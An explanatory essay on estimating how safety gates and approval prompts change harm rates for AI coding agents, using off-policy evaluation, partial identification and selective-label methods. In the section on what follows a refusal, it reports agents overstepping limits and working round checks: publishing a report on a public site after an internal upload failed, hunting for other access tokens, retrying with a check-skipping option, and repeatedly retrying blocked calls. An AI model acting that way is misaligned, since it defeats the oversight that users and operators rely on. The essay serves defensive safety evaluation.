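Suppose an agent writes a database migration and then runs it without pausing. If the current predictions are 4% harm for running it and 1% for pausing first, the writing step's target under an always-pause policy is 1%, even though the logged agent didn't pause. The method can therefore learn from the early part of a session even if the logging policy later departed from the target policy. But if the 1% is wrong, the error also spreads to the earlier steps.

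Jiang and Li add the doubly robust correction at every step, working backwards from the end of the session. Write V̂(x) for the average of Q̂(x, a) over the target policy's actions. Then

Dₜ = V̂(xₜ) + [π(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ)] × [Yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ)]

with D set to zero after the last step. The estimated harm rate is the average of D₁ over the logged sessions. With Q̂ = 0 everywhere, this reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

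Expanding the formula shows that the residual at step 40 is still multiplied by the product of all the ratios up to that step. A better model makes the residuals smaller but can't eliminate this problem. Jiang and Li prove that when each situation consists of the full history and the analyst assumes nothing more about the environment, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q̂. A coding agent's situations are full histories, so a team that wants lower variance than that has to accept some bias or make further assumptions.

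One such assumption is that situations recur, which allows the analyst to replace the product with the ratio of how often the two policies visit each situation. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, combine this ratio with an outcome model and cap it at a level τ, so that each residual gets the weight

min[d_π(x) / d_π₀(x), τ] × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

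The cap rises as the record gets longer, so the bias it causes shrinks. If the uncapped ratio has a finite variance and the analyst estimates the inputs well enough, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the record's length. If the ratios are more extreme, the error shrinks more slowly.

Capping the weights distorts a doubly robust estimate less than a plain importance sampling estimate, because it limits the correction to the model's estimate rather than the outcome itself. Capping the pause weights in log B at 10 shrinks the correction from −30 to −15, so the estimate for always pausing becomes 155 harms per 100,000, partway back to the model's 170. Plain importance sampling with the same cap gave 110, because it had no model estimate to make up for the harms the cap removed.

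Mehrabi and Wager tested their capped estimator on a simulated queue. The logging policy chose the option that brings more arrivals 10% of the time, while the target policy always chose it. With records of 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the capped estimator had a lower mean squared error than the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Mehrabi and Wager gave both estimators the exact situation ratios, which a real team would have to learn. The capped estimator caps only the situation ratio and requires the logging policy to have taken the target policy's actions, so it does not help with log A.

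### How the estimators compare

Jiang and Li first tested their estimator on a standard control problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. With 5,000 sessions recorded under a random policy, the estimator was more accurate than both plain and self-normalised importance sampling at all four levels of similarity between the policies. On a sailing problem with 2,500 sessions, self-normalised importance sampling matched it at two of the four levels. They also tried to use the estimates to reject new policies they had deliberately made worse than the old one. With 5,000 sessions, relying on the doubly robust estimates was at least as safe as relying on importance sampling.

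*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) reported less favourable results from a larger comparison of 33 methods in eight simulated environments, ranging from small graphs to an Atari racing game. The study measured the true value of each target policy by running it 10,000 times. No method was consistently best. The most successful one, which uses doubly robust estimation for part of a session and the model's predictions for the rest, came within 10% of the best result in 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q evaluation on its own did so in about 24%, and self-normalised per-decision importance sampling in about 5%.

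Voloshin and colleagues found that direct methods often did better than their doubly robust versions when data were scarce, outcomes were random or the analyst had to estimate the propensities. The doubly robust versions did better when data were plentiful or the model was badly wrong, for instance because it lacked information about the state of the environment. In logs of a gated agent, pauses and harms are rare, which favours the direct method, but a model of something as complicated as a coding session may well be badly wrong, which favours the doubly robust version.

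They also found that the difference between the policies at each step can matter more than session length. In one test, lengthening the sessions increased the error about tenfold, while a comparable increase in the per-step difference increased it a hundredfold. A gate can create a large difference even though it may act at only one step in a session, because it can replace an action the agent nearly always takes with one it almost never takes.

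*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) later made such comparisons easier to repeat by providing shared data and code, along with an evaluation of leading methods. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the benchmark measures both how close an estimate comes to a policy's true value and how well it identifies the best policies in a group. The survey notes that a team deploying a policy may need the value itself to judge the cost and danger. An estimator could rank a list of gates correctly even if it overstated every harm rate by half.

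### A test on an agent's choice of tools

*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) provides evidence from a setting closer to AI agents. The experiment simulates office tasks, such as reading documents, closing support tickets and applying customer discounts, with eleven working tools. In each task, the system either chooses one complete tool call or abstains. The logging policy picked the lowest-cost permitted call 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random among the permitted options, so Li knew the propensities exactly.

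Li scored each policy on task success and deducted points for cost, unsafe outcomes and access to unnecessary records. The true score came from running the policy on the same test tasks in a freshly reset environment. The main comparison covered five runs in each of six settings, with 6,000 training and 2,000 test decisions per run. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated scores. Most ordinary policies scored between about 0.35 and 0.6.

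| Setting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean observations | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| Noisy observations | 0.0183 | 0.0118 |
| Shifted environment | 0.0948 | 0.0227 |
| Linear models | 0.0139 | 0.0272 |
| Higher weight on cost | 0.0178 | 0.0080 |
| Penalty for delay | 0.0166 | 0.0111 |

In the shifted environment, services failed more often, information was more often out of date, and the system revoked permission for 12% of tasks before the chosen call could run. The outcome model came from data collected before these changes, so its predictions were poor. The doubly robust estimator corrected them using test logs from the shifted environment. This is a good argument for collecting a small new log after conditions change, but it doesn't show that a correction based on old logs can predict the effect of a change.

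In the linear setting, which used simpler models, the direct method was about twice as accurate as the doubly robust estimator. In the first version of the study, the doubly robust estimator had been more accurate in this setting too, but that version compared it with a direct model that predicted success and unsafe outcomes and subtracted standard costs, even for calls that failed or never ran. In the new comparison, fitting the direct model to the full realised score reduced its error from 0.0870 to 0.0139. Much of the doubly robust estimator's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a weak model.

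Li also tested policies designed to be more cautious. They abstained unless the training log had at least five examples of the same action in a matching situation and the predicted score, minus a penalty for disagreement between models, was high enough. In the noisy setting, the cautious version of the doubly robust policy acted on 43% of tasks, compared with 74% for the ordinary version, and its success rate fell from 58% to 38%. Unsafe outcomes occurred in 0.88% of all tasks under the cautious policy and 0.81% under the ordinary one.

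That is about 88 unsafe outcomes in 10,000 test tasks for the cautious policy and 81 for the less cautious one, too small a difference to show that caution made things worse. But the cautious policy acted on far fewer tasks, so it should have had fewer chances to cause harm. The unsafe rate per task acted on rose from about 1.1% to 2.0%. The cautious policy mostly abstained from calls that would have been harmless, because its rules were triggered by unfamiliar situations, and the danger was often in familiar ones where an approval was out of date. A simple policy that always used the most complete tool, which checked approvals and limits before changing anything, acted on 81% of tasks and had no unsafe outcomes.

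### Estimators without response probabilities

For free text, the correction relies on the same tiny propensities that make importance sampling unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan expected doubly robust estimation to beat the direct method in their test of chat models, but it ranked 94.1% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the direct method. Coverage in the logs was so poor that the correction added noise instead of information. *OTROPE* explains that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction usually almost vanishes and leaves the outcome model's bias in place, but an occasional huge weight makes the estimate jump.

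Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that drops the weights and adds the plain average residual from the old responses. This works only if the average residual would be the same on the new policy's responses. *OTROPE* keeps the weights but gives more weight to old responses that are similar in meaning to the new ones. It starts with old responses that people have scored and unscored new responses from the target model. An automatic judge scores both sets. To measure similarity, an embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The final estimate is the judge's average score for the new responses plus the weighted average of its residuals on the old ones.

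On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model responses, *OTROPE* estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's answers with an average error of 4.9 percentage points. The doubly robust estimator's error was 8.8 points, but it used approximate weights because the models' probabilities weren't available. With a cruder representation based on word counts and a majority vote among the automatic judges, the doubly robust estimator did slightly better, with an error of 10.5 points compared with 11.4 for *OTROPE*.

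The method covers only single responses, and it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on texts with similar embeddings. This assumption is plausible for chat answers but risky for commands. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a user's home directory, so their embeddings may be similar even though only the second does serious harm.

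## When the logs lack the cautious action

Log A contains no pauses, so importance sampling's estimate of 80 harms per 100,000 sessions for the always-pause policy is not evidence about pausing. Neither is a doubly robust estimate. Log A can still give a range for the harm rate under the gate and a threshold that the gate has to meet to do any good.

### Missing outcomes counted as zero

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give a formula for the error. Let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in situation x. On average, importance sampling misses the true value by

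bias = −E[Σ π(a | x) m(x, a)], summed over the actions in U(x)

The estimate omits harm from actions the log never recorded. In log A, that action is pausing, which the new policy chooses in 3% of sessions. The estimate is 80 harms per 100,000 sessions regardless of how often the paused sessions end in harm. If 2% of them did, the true figure would be 140, and if 10% did, it would be 380.

The direction of the error depends on what the team counts, because an action without records adds nothing to the total. Recommender systems usually count clicks or purchases, so such an action looks worthless, but it looks perfectly safe when the team counts harms. If the team counts sessions without harm, the action looks harmful. Of the 97,000 unflagged sessions, 96,920 ended without harm, and the flagged sessions get zero weight, so the implied number of harms is 100,000 − 96,920 = 3,080. Self-normalisation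 doesn't fix this. It divides the 80 harms by 97,000 instead of 100,000, which gives about 82 per 100,000 and in effect assumes that paused sessions are as safe as unflagged ones.

The error is most harmful when a team uses the estimates to choose among gates. A gate that paused in every session would match no records in log A, so its estimated harm would be zero and it would rank first. Sachdeva and colleagues measure this risk with the *support divergence*, the average probability that a policy takes an action missing from the logs. In their example, outcomes range from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions at least 60% of the time, a search based on importance sampling may select it, even with unlimited data.

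They consider three remedies. The first is to forbid every action that has no records, which in log A would forbid pausing and leave the team with the old agent. The second is to fill the gaps with predictions, which brings back the biases of the direct method. The third, which worked best for them, is to consider only policies that rarely take unrecorded actions. For a gate, this means considering only gates that seldom intervene.

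In longer sessions, a single missing action is enough to cause the problem. Chen and colleagues explain in their survey that a session's weight is undefined if the logging policy could never have taken one of the target policy's steps, even if the logs cover the other steps well. Sessions without such a step keep their weights, so the unflagged sessions in log A are still useful.

### The worst-case range

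The unflagged sessions contribute 80 harms under either policy. The flagged sessions could contribute any number from 0 to 3,000 once the agent pauses. Therefore

80 ≤ harms per 100,000 sessions with the gate ≤ 3,080

The harm rate under the gate lies between 0.08% and 3.08%. The old policy's rate of 0.2% falls inside this range, so log A can't show whether the gate would reduce harm.

Statisticians call this *partial identification*, because the data fix only a range for the answer, however many records there are. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, trace this kind of range to the economist Charles Manski. Calculating it requires only that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, here 0 and 1. Its width is the share of sessions in which the new policy takes an unrecorded action, so ten million sessions with the same share of flags would fix the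 ends more precisely but still leave a gap of three percentage points. The two importance sampling estimates above, 80 from counting harms and 3,080 from counting sessions without harm, are the ends of the range.

The gate could prevent as many as 120 harms per 100,000 sessions or add as many as 2,880. A team that judged every change by its worst case would never adopt a gate based on log A alone. Nobody expects all 3,000 pauses to end in harm, but the reasons for ruling that out must come from outside the log.

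### The break-even rate

Let h be the unknown share of flagged sessions that still end in harm after the gate steps in. The gate reduces harm if

80 + 3,000h < 200

which means h must be below 120/3,000, or 4%. This is the *break-even rate*. More generally, if p is the share of sessions that the gate flags and h₀ is the harm rate in those sessions when the agent runs on, then

change in harm rate = p × (h − h₀)

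The log supplies both p and h₀, and the break-even rate is h₀. With 120 harms in 3,000 sessions, the 95% interval for h₀ runs from about 3.3% to 4.8%. Log A therefore gives a fairly precise estimate of how well pausing must work to break even, though it can't show whether pausing works that well.

When a gate flags more harmless sessions, a lower rate of harm from pausing is enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose the team widened the gate to flag 10,000 sessions, and the extra 7,000 contained 10 harms. The break-even rate would fall to 1.3% for the whole gate, but it would be about 0.14% for the extra sessions alone. Widening the gate would therefore do more harm than good if more than one in 700 of the extra pauses caused harm. The team should check the extra sessions separately, because the benefit from the original 3,000 could hide a net harm from the other 7,000.

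The standard also becomes stricter if interruptions are undesirable in themselves. A team that would accept one extra harm to avoid 200 interruptions treats each interruption as 0.5% of a harm, which lowers the limit for h from 4% to 3.5%.

We can then compare the break-even rate with evidence from elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. If users refused the same share of the 120 harmful actions in log A, and every refusal prevented the harm, pausing would prevent about 16 harms. The gate would still increase harm overall if interrupting the other 2,880 sessions caused more than about 16 new harms, or one per 180 sessions.

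### Known differences between unknown levels

A team often needs to know only which of two policies is safer, and it may be able to find out without knowing the harm rate of either. Li gives the condition for a single decision. Write d(a | x) for the probability that one policy takes action a in situation x minus the probability that the other does. The difference between their harm rates is the average of Σ d(a | x) m(x, a). If outcomes lie between l and u, the data fix this difference to within a range of width

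W = (u − l) × E[Σ |d(a | x)|], summed over the actions in U(x)

The logs determine m for the recorded actions. For an unrecorded action, m could be anything from l to u, so its term can vary by |d(a | x)| × (u − l). If both policies take that action with the same probability, d is zero and the unknown outcome doesn't affect the difference. The difference is therefore known if the policies assign different probabilities only to actions that the logs contain.

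Suppose two proposed gates would both pause in the same 3,000 sessions of log A, but one also makes the agent list the matching files before every deletion in the other sessions. The old agent listed files before a random selection of deletions, so the logs include deletions with and without the listing. Neither gate's harm rate is known to within less than three percentage points, but the harm from pausing is the same for both and cancels when they are compared, so the data can show which gate is safer.

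Partial agreement between two gates also narrows the comparison between them. Suppose gate X pauses in all 3,000 flagged sessions, while gate Y exempts 200 of them, in which the old agent caused 2 harms. Total harms per 100,000 sessions would be between 80 and 3,080 under X and between 82 and 2,882 under Y. The gates differ only in the 200 exempted sessions, so X would lead to between 2 fewer harms than Y and 198 more. Subtracting one total range from the other would give a much wider range, from 2,802 fewer to 2,998 more, because it ignores the sessions that the gates treat identically.

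The formula doesn't improve the comparison between the old agent and the gate. The old agent never pauses, so nothing cancels and W is still three percentage points. Li suggests a fallback that keeps the old policy's action wherever the two policies disagree and the logs lack either choice. In five test runs, this always made the difference identifiable, though neither policy's level was. But with log A, the fallback would remove every pause and keep whatever risks the old policy had.

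Cancellation requires a pause to have the same effect under both policies, which may not be true if one gate interrupts people much more often than the other. In a longer session, the two policies must also behave identically after the pause. Any later difference between them would occur in a part of the session that the logs don't cover.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest way to narrow the range for log A is to assume that a pause never causes a harm the agent would otherwise have avoided. The flagged sessions then contribute at most their original 120 harms, and the range shrinks from 80–3,080 to 80–200. But making this assumption decides the team's question in advance, because it means the gate can't cause more harms than it prevents. The assumption needs evidence, since Vasudev and colleagues found that interventions turned some successful runs into failures.

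Other methods extrapolate from situations in which the old policy was cautious to similar situations in which it wasn't. They don't work on log A, which has no pauses, but they can work on logs from the many systems that already have a gate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a gate scores each command's risk from 0 to 1 and always pauses the agent above 0.8, and someone proposes lowering the threshold to 0.6. Just above 0.8, 3% of paused sessions end in harm. Between 0.6 and 0.8, where the agent has never paused, 3.5% of sessions end in harm, so 3.5% is the break-even rate for the change.

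Khan and colleagues assume that the harm rate after a given action changes gradually from one situation to another, by no more than L for each unit of distance between them. A recorded situation x′ then limits the harm rate in an unrecorded situation x:

m(x′) − L × distance(x, x′) ≤ m(x) ≤ m(x′) + L × distance(x, x′)

The analyst applies this to every recorded situation and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If the harm rate after a pause can change by at most one percentage point for each 0.1 of risk score, it must lie between 2% and 4% at a score of 0.7. If the affected sessions have scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, their average harm rate must also lie between 2% and 4%. This range is far narrower than 0% to 100% but still includes the break-even rate of 3.5%. If the harm rate could change three times as fast, the range would be 0.75% to 6%.

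The choice of L therefore largely determines the answer, and the data can show only that a value is too small. Khan and colleagues tested this on a standard yeast classification dataset after removing some of the logging policy's actions. The fitted outcomes were smooth enough for L = 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 records but only about 11% of samples of 10,000, so the larger samples usually showed that L = 2 was too small. Values of 3 and above remained consistent with the data, and their ranges nearly always contained the true answer. But at L = 5, the expected outcome can go from 0 to 1 when just one of the eight measurements changes by 0.2, so each record is informative only about very similar cases.

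The team also has to choose a distance measure that reflects danger. A risk score might, but similarity of wording does not.

Assuming that harm after a pause never becomes less likely as commands get riskier can be more useful than assuming that its rate changes smoothly. Under the first assumption, the rate between 0.6 and 0.8 can't exceed the 3% seen just above the old threshold. That is below the break-even rate, so lowering the threshold would reduce harm. But the assumption might fail if people approve a routine-looking request at 0.65 without reading it and study one at 0.85. Harm after a pause could then be more likely for the milder commands.

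*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system there adds up points for an arrestee's record and current charge, and a total of four or more triggers a warning to the judge about the risk of new violent crime. In 948 of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the scores. But the scoring followed a fixed rule, so no judge received the warning for an arrestee with three points.

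Ben-Michael and colleagues considered every outcome model that fitted the data and met assumptions such as smoothness. They then looked for the scoring rule with the best worst-case result across these models. Where the data don't show whether a change would help, the method keeps the existing rule. When they gave violent crime a low weight, they found that the system could safely classify more people as low-risk, but at a high weight the method kept the existing rule. It also left the overall bail recommendations unchanged, because the data were too noisy to justify a change.

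"Safe" here means that the resulting policy should be no worse than the existing one if the assumptions hold. This is caution about changing the policy, which is different from caution in the policy's actions. If the existing agent has no gate, this principle would leave it without one unless the evidence for a gate was strong.

A team needs weaker assumptions to compare actions close to a threshold. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, compare cases just either side of a fixed rule's threshold. Commands scoring 0.79 and 0.81 should be almost equally dangerous, but the agent runs the first and pauses before the second. If 5% of sessions just below the threshold end in harm, compared with 3% just above it, pausing prevents about two harms per 100 sessions at that point. This supports a small move of the threshold in either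 direction. To evaluate larger moves, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference between the two actions is the same in every situation. That assumption would be hard to defend for a gate, because pausing can prevent few harms among commands that are nearly always harmless.

The range disappears if the team knows what follows a refusal. Lenders do know this, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on experience with a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer approved an application that a stricter model would have refused, the company's records showed whether the borrower had repaid. The outcome of a refusal needed no record, because an applicant can't default on a loan they never received. The company could therefore test a stricter rule on its old data.

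For log A, the equivalent assumption is that a blocked command does nothing and no other harm follows. If that held, the estimate of 80 harms would be correct. A team can make the assumption true by definition if it counts only damage done by the blocked commands themselves, but it would then miss any damage the agent did by another route or by leaving a job half done. Similarly, counting only defaults in lending omits the harm to applicants who are needlessly refused.

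### When a gate hides what it blocks

D'Amour's lender couldn't use its records to test a more lenient model, because it had no repayment data for people the model would have approved but the loan officer refused. A gate that is already running creates the same problem. Its logs record what the agent did after each block, but not what the blocked command would have done.

Suppose the gate has blocked commands in 3,000 of 100,000 sessions, and the team wants to stop blocking in 500 of those 3,000. Five of the 500 ended in harm despite the block. Without the blocks, anywhere from 0 to 500 of them could have ended in harm, so the change could do anything from preventing 5 harms to adding 495.

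An outcome model trained on the commands that the gate let through may be badly misleading. If the gate is good at blocking dangerous database commands, the ones it allows will rarely cause damage. The model may then learn that database commands are safe and predict that the blocked ones would have been safe too. This error makes the gate seem less necessary than it is, and the gap grows as the gate gets better at blocking dangerous commands.

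Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the outcome that a model tries to predict, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases have them. In their bail example, only released defendants have labels, and these defendants are not a random sample because judges try to release the people who seem least risky.

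Judges also respond to things nobody records, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If these impressions are informative, jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with the same file, and a model trained on the released ones will underestimate the risk of the jailed ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers saw. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no outcomes of releasing such defendants to reweight. One response is to treat a case as high-risk when experts consistently reject it, but this builds in any mistake they all share.

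### Lenient and strict judges

The bail studies got around part of the problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Judges therefore see similar groups of defendants, but some release many more than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and selects the riskiest 10 for jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge releases, all with recorded outcomes. If 8 of these 80 fail to appear, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm's choice of whom to jail was better than the strict judge's.

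Researchers call this method *contraction* because it only shrinks the group that a lenient judge released. It therefore tests a stricter rule, and it relies on knowing that a jailed defendant can't miss a court date by choice or commit a crime outside. The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judge having already jailed ten people, perhaps for good reasons that aren't in the file, so the method doesn't test the algorithm alone.

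In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the random assignment of judges to make a much broader comparison. In a policy simulation, following an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by about 42% without increasing crime. They found similar results in a national dataset. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges often treat noise as information.

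Both headline figures depend on releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the simulation had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Comparing lenient and strict judges can test these estimates only for the kinds of defendants whom lenient judges release, because there are no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail.

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) examine how much the random assignment can establish. They treat the judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the decision, is unrelated to the defendant's hidden traits, and affects the recorded outcome only through the decision. Even then, determining the risk exactly requires a further assumption, such as that unrecorded information changes every judge's probability of release by the same amount. They consider such assumptions too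 strong for many real cases.

Without an extra assumption, each judge's records give only a range for how many defendants would fail to appear if everyone were released. Suppose judge A releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to appear. If all 100 had been released, between 18 and 28 would have failed to appear, depending on the ten in jail. Judge B releases 80 of 100, and 20 of them fail to appear, so the range is 20 to 40. Because the two groups of defendants are alike on average, both ranges must contain the true rate, which therefore lies between 20% and 28%. In a test with 10,459 home loans and ten simulated loan officers, classifiers trained on these ranges did better than classifiers trained on the exact formula, even when the formula's extra assumption was true. The exact formula requires dividing one estimate by another, which is often unstable.

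D'Amour explains a related result by Ben-Michael and others for comparing human decisions with those an algorithm would have made alone. Let ℓ be the cost of a needless refusal relative to a bad approval. With one group of human decision-makers and no other information about the cases, the difference in average cost is known only to within

(1 + ℓ) × P(the human refuses and the algorithm approves)

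Each case that the human refused and the algorithm would approve could favour the algorithm by ℓ, if the applicant would have repaid, or the human by 1, if not. The width of the range comes entirely from these cases, because those that the human approved and the algorithm would refuse add no uncertainty. D'Amour adds that a randomised trial comparing people working with and without an algorithm's advice can determine the difference exactly. The number of applicants who would have repaid is unknown, but it is the same on average in both groups and so cancels out.

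Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that a new rule can sometimes be proved better even though some outcomes are missing. They study a classifier's accuracy for two groups and its fairness between them. Since nothing restricts the missing outcomes, any values for them fit the data. They fill in the missing outcomes so that the existing rule was right in all of those cases. If a new rule is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it is better under any other values too. To calculate the exact accuracy, they need to assume that missing outcomes resemble recorded ones with the same characteristics, and that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome recorded.

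The same reasoning can help compare a new gate with the current one when the new gate is looser in some places and stricter in others. Suppose the new gate would allow 50 commands that the current gate blocks and block 1,000 that the current gate allows, and 90 of those 1,000 caused harm. In the worst case, all 50 newly allowed commands cause harm that the current gate prevents. If blocking prevents the other 90 harms and causes none, the new gate still leads to 40 fewer harms than the current one. This result again assumes that nothing bad follows a refusal.

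### Which logs can test which change

| Log | Can it test a stricter gate? | Can it test a looser gate? |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, as in log A | Only if the outcome of a refusal is known | There is no gate to loosen |
| One gate with a fixed threshold | Close to the threshold, or if the outcome of a refusal is known | Only close to the threshold |
| Several gates assigned at random | Yes, up to the strictest one in use | Yes, down to the most lenient one in use |
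| Pauses at random, as in log B | Yes, in the flagged sessions | Yes, in the flagged sessions |

Courts and lenders can test a stricter rule on the records of a lenient one because a refusal determines the outcome they measure (a loan that is never made can't default). They can test a looser rule only on cases that some decision-maker approved, or by approving a few at random that they would otherwise refuse. A coding agent keeps working after a refusal, so a team with log A also lacks the evidence to test a stricter gate, unless it can establish what the agent would do next.

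## What happens after the gate steps in

Until the gate refuses an action, the session runs just as it would have without the gate. To the agent, the refusal is another event in the session, like an error message or a failed test, and the task is still unfinished. Every later situation has a refusal in its history, and log A contains no such situations. A block therefore in effect starts a new session partway through the old task, rather than ending a harm.

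### From a refusal to an outcome

Suppose a user of Claude Code's auto mode asks the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent proposes deleting a group of them from the remote repository. A second model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and judges that the request did not authorise the deletion, so the command doesn't run. The agent receives the refusal in place of the command's output, with an instruction not to work around the block, and its next proposal may go through the same check. The system brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If the agent is running without a user interface, Anthropic explains, the system ends the process instead.

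The agent may then retry, try another route, ask the user or give up. If it asks, the user may approve the command, rephrase the request, switch the gate off or do the job with another tool. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who still want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If they run it themselves and it causes harm, the agent's log contains only a successful block.

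An obstacle can also lead an agent to try something riskier. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In a third, a deployment failed a check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. A refusal is also an obstacle, but unlike an ordinary error, it comes with a reason and an instruction.

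Suppose the team in the running example replaces its pause with a block of this kind, in the same 3,000 flagged sessions. The harm rate after the block is an average over the ways a session can continue, weighted by how common each one is. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| What follows the block | Share of sessions | Harm rate | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a safer way | 70% | 1% | 21 |
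| The agent gets the same result by another route | 10% | 10% | 30 |
| A person approves the command | 15% | 4% | 18 |
| The agent stops with the job unfinished | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| All flagged sessions | 100% | 2.4% | 72 |

That is 48 fewer harms than in log A. But if the agent found another route in 30% of the sessions and a safer way in only 50%, there would be 126 harms, or 4.2%, which is above the break-even rate. Log A can't supply any of the shares or harm rates in the table.

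*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this sequence. It ran five models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a gate that checked every tool call against formal rules. When refusals gave no reason, the gate blocked 983 calls for only 620 different actions, because the agents kept retrying. For 34 of these actions (5.5%), the agent went on to meet the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation, and then completed the action properly. When refusals named the broken rule and gave a hint, the gate blocked 719 calls for 526 actions, and agents went on to complete 48 of these actions properly (9.1%).

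The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with reasons. Only the drop for bare refusals was too large to put down to chance. The wording of a refusal is therefore part of the policy the team is judging. Counting blocked calls can also overstate the harm a gate prevents. The gate blocked 983 calls under bare refusals, while in the same number of sessions without it, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed something. The 983 blocked calls include repeated attempts and calls that would have failed anyway.

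Retries can go on for a long time. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a guard that blocked 50 calls in a row from one agent, each time requiring the agent to ask the user for confirmation first. *MENTOR*'s own gate suggests a specific call that the rules allow. Other systems, including Claude Code, limit retries. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permits a set number, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Because gates differ in what they do after a block, two that flag the same commands can have different harm rates.

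A retry limit also makes it harder to tell from old records what the gate would have done. If the classifier flags three commands in a row in a session from log A, the gate still might not have called a person, because the agent might never have proposed the second command after the gate refused the first.

Harm may also follow when the agent stops. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested guards on language models that steered a simulated car. A guard that only stopped the model had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the guard stepped in. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guard. On a real road, a car that nobody is steering keeps moving. A database migration that stops halfway may cause trouble hours later. A team therefore has to keep recording outcomes after the agent stops.

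Pandya and colleagues also found that the timing of the intervention matters. A monitor trained to recognise only whether the next action would cause a crash often stepped in too late for recovery. Their own guard, which learned to predict later consequences and choose corrective actions, had the highest success rate with every model they tested.

### The person as part of the policy

If a gate refers commands to a person, the target policy includes that person's answers. Such a gate stops a dangerous command only if it flags the command and the person refuses it. The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

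The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the commands they reviewed, while the testers refused 143. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

These counts also imply that the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands and both let 110 through. If the classifier had only flagged commands and left the decision to the testers, the combination would have stopped those 137, or 13%. That is about as much protection as people gave alone, and far less than a gate that blocks automatically would give. The figure may be too low for a gate that rarely prompts, because people probably give a rare warning more attention than a routine prompt.

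The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking people more often can therefore make each prompt less protective. If the 120 harmful sessions in log A each contained one dangerous command, people would stop about 20 of them at the higher rate and 6 at the lower one. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who approve everything quickly may also be the ones who get through the most prompts.

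Users approve 97% of prompts in real use (93% in an earlier post by Anthropic), but most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, which shows that they are willing to say no when a question seems to need thought.

The tester study did not measure harm. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved a command, so approvals had no consequences. The testers were not working on their own code, which people may guard more carefully. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often harder to spot. The study also stopped measuring once the tester answered, so it has no data on what an agent would have done after a refusal, which a team needs to calculate a harm rate.

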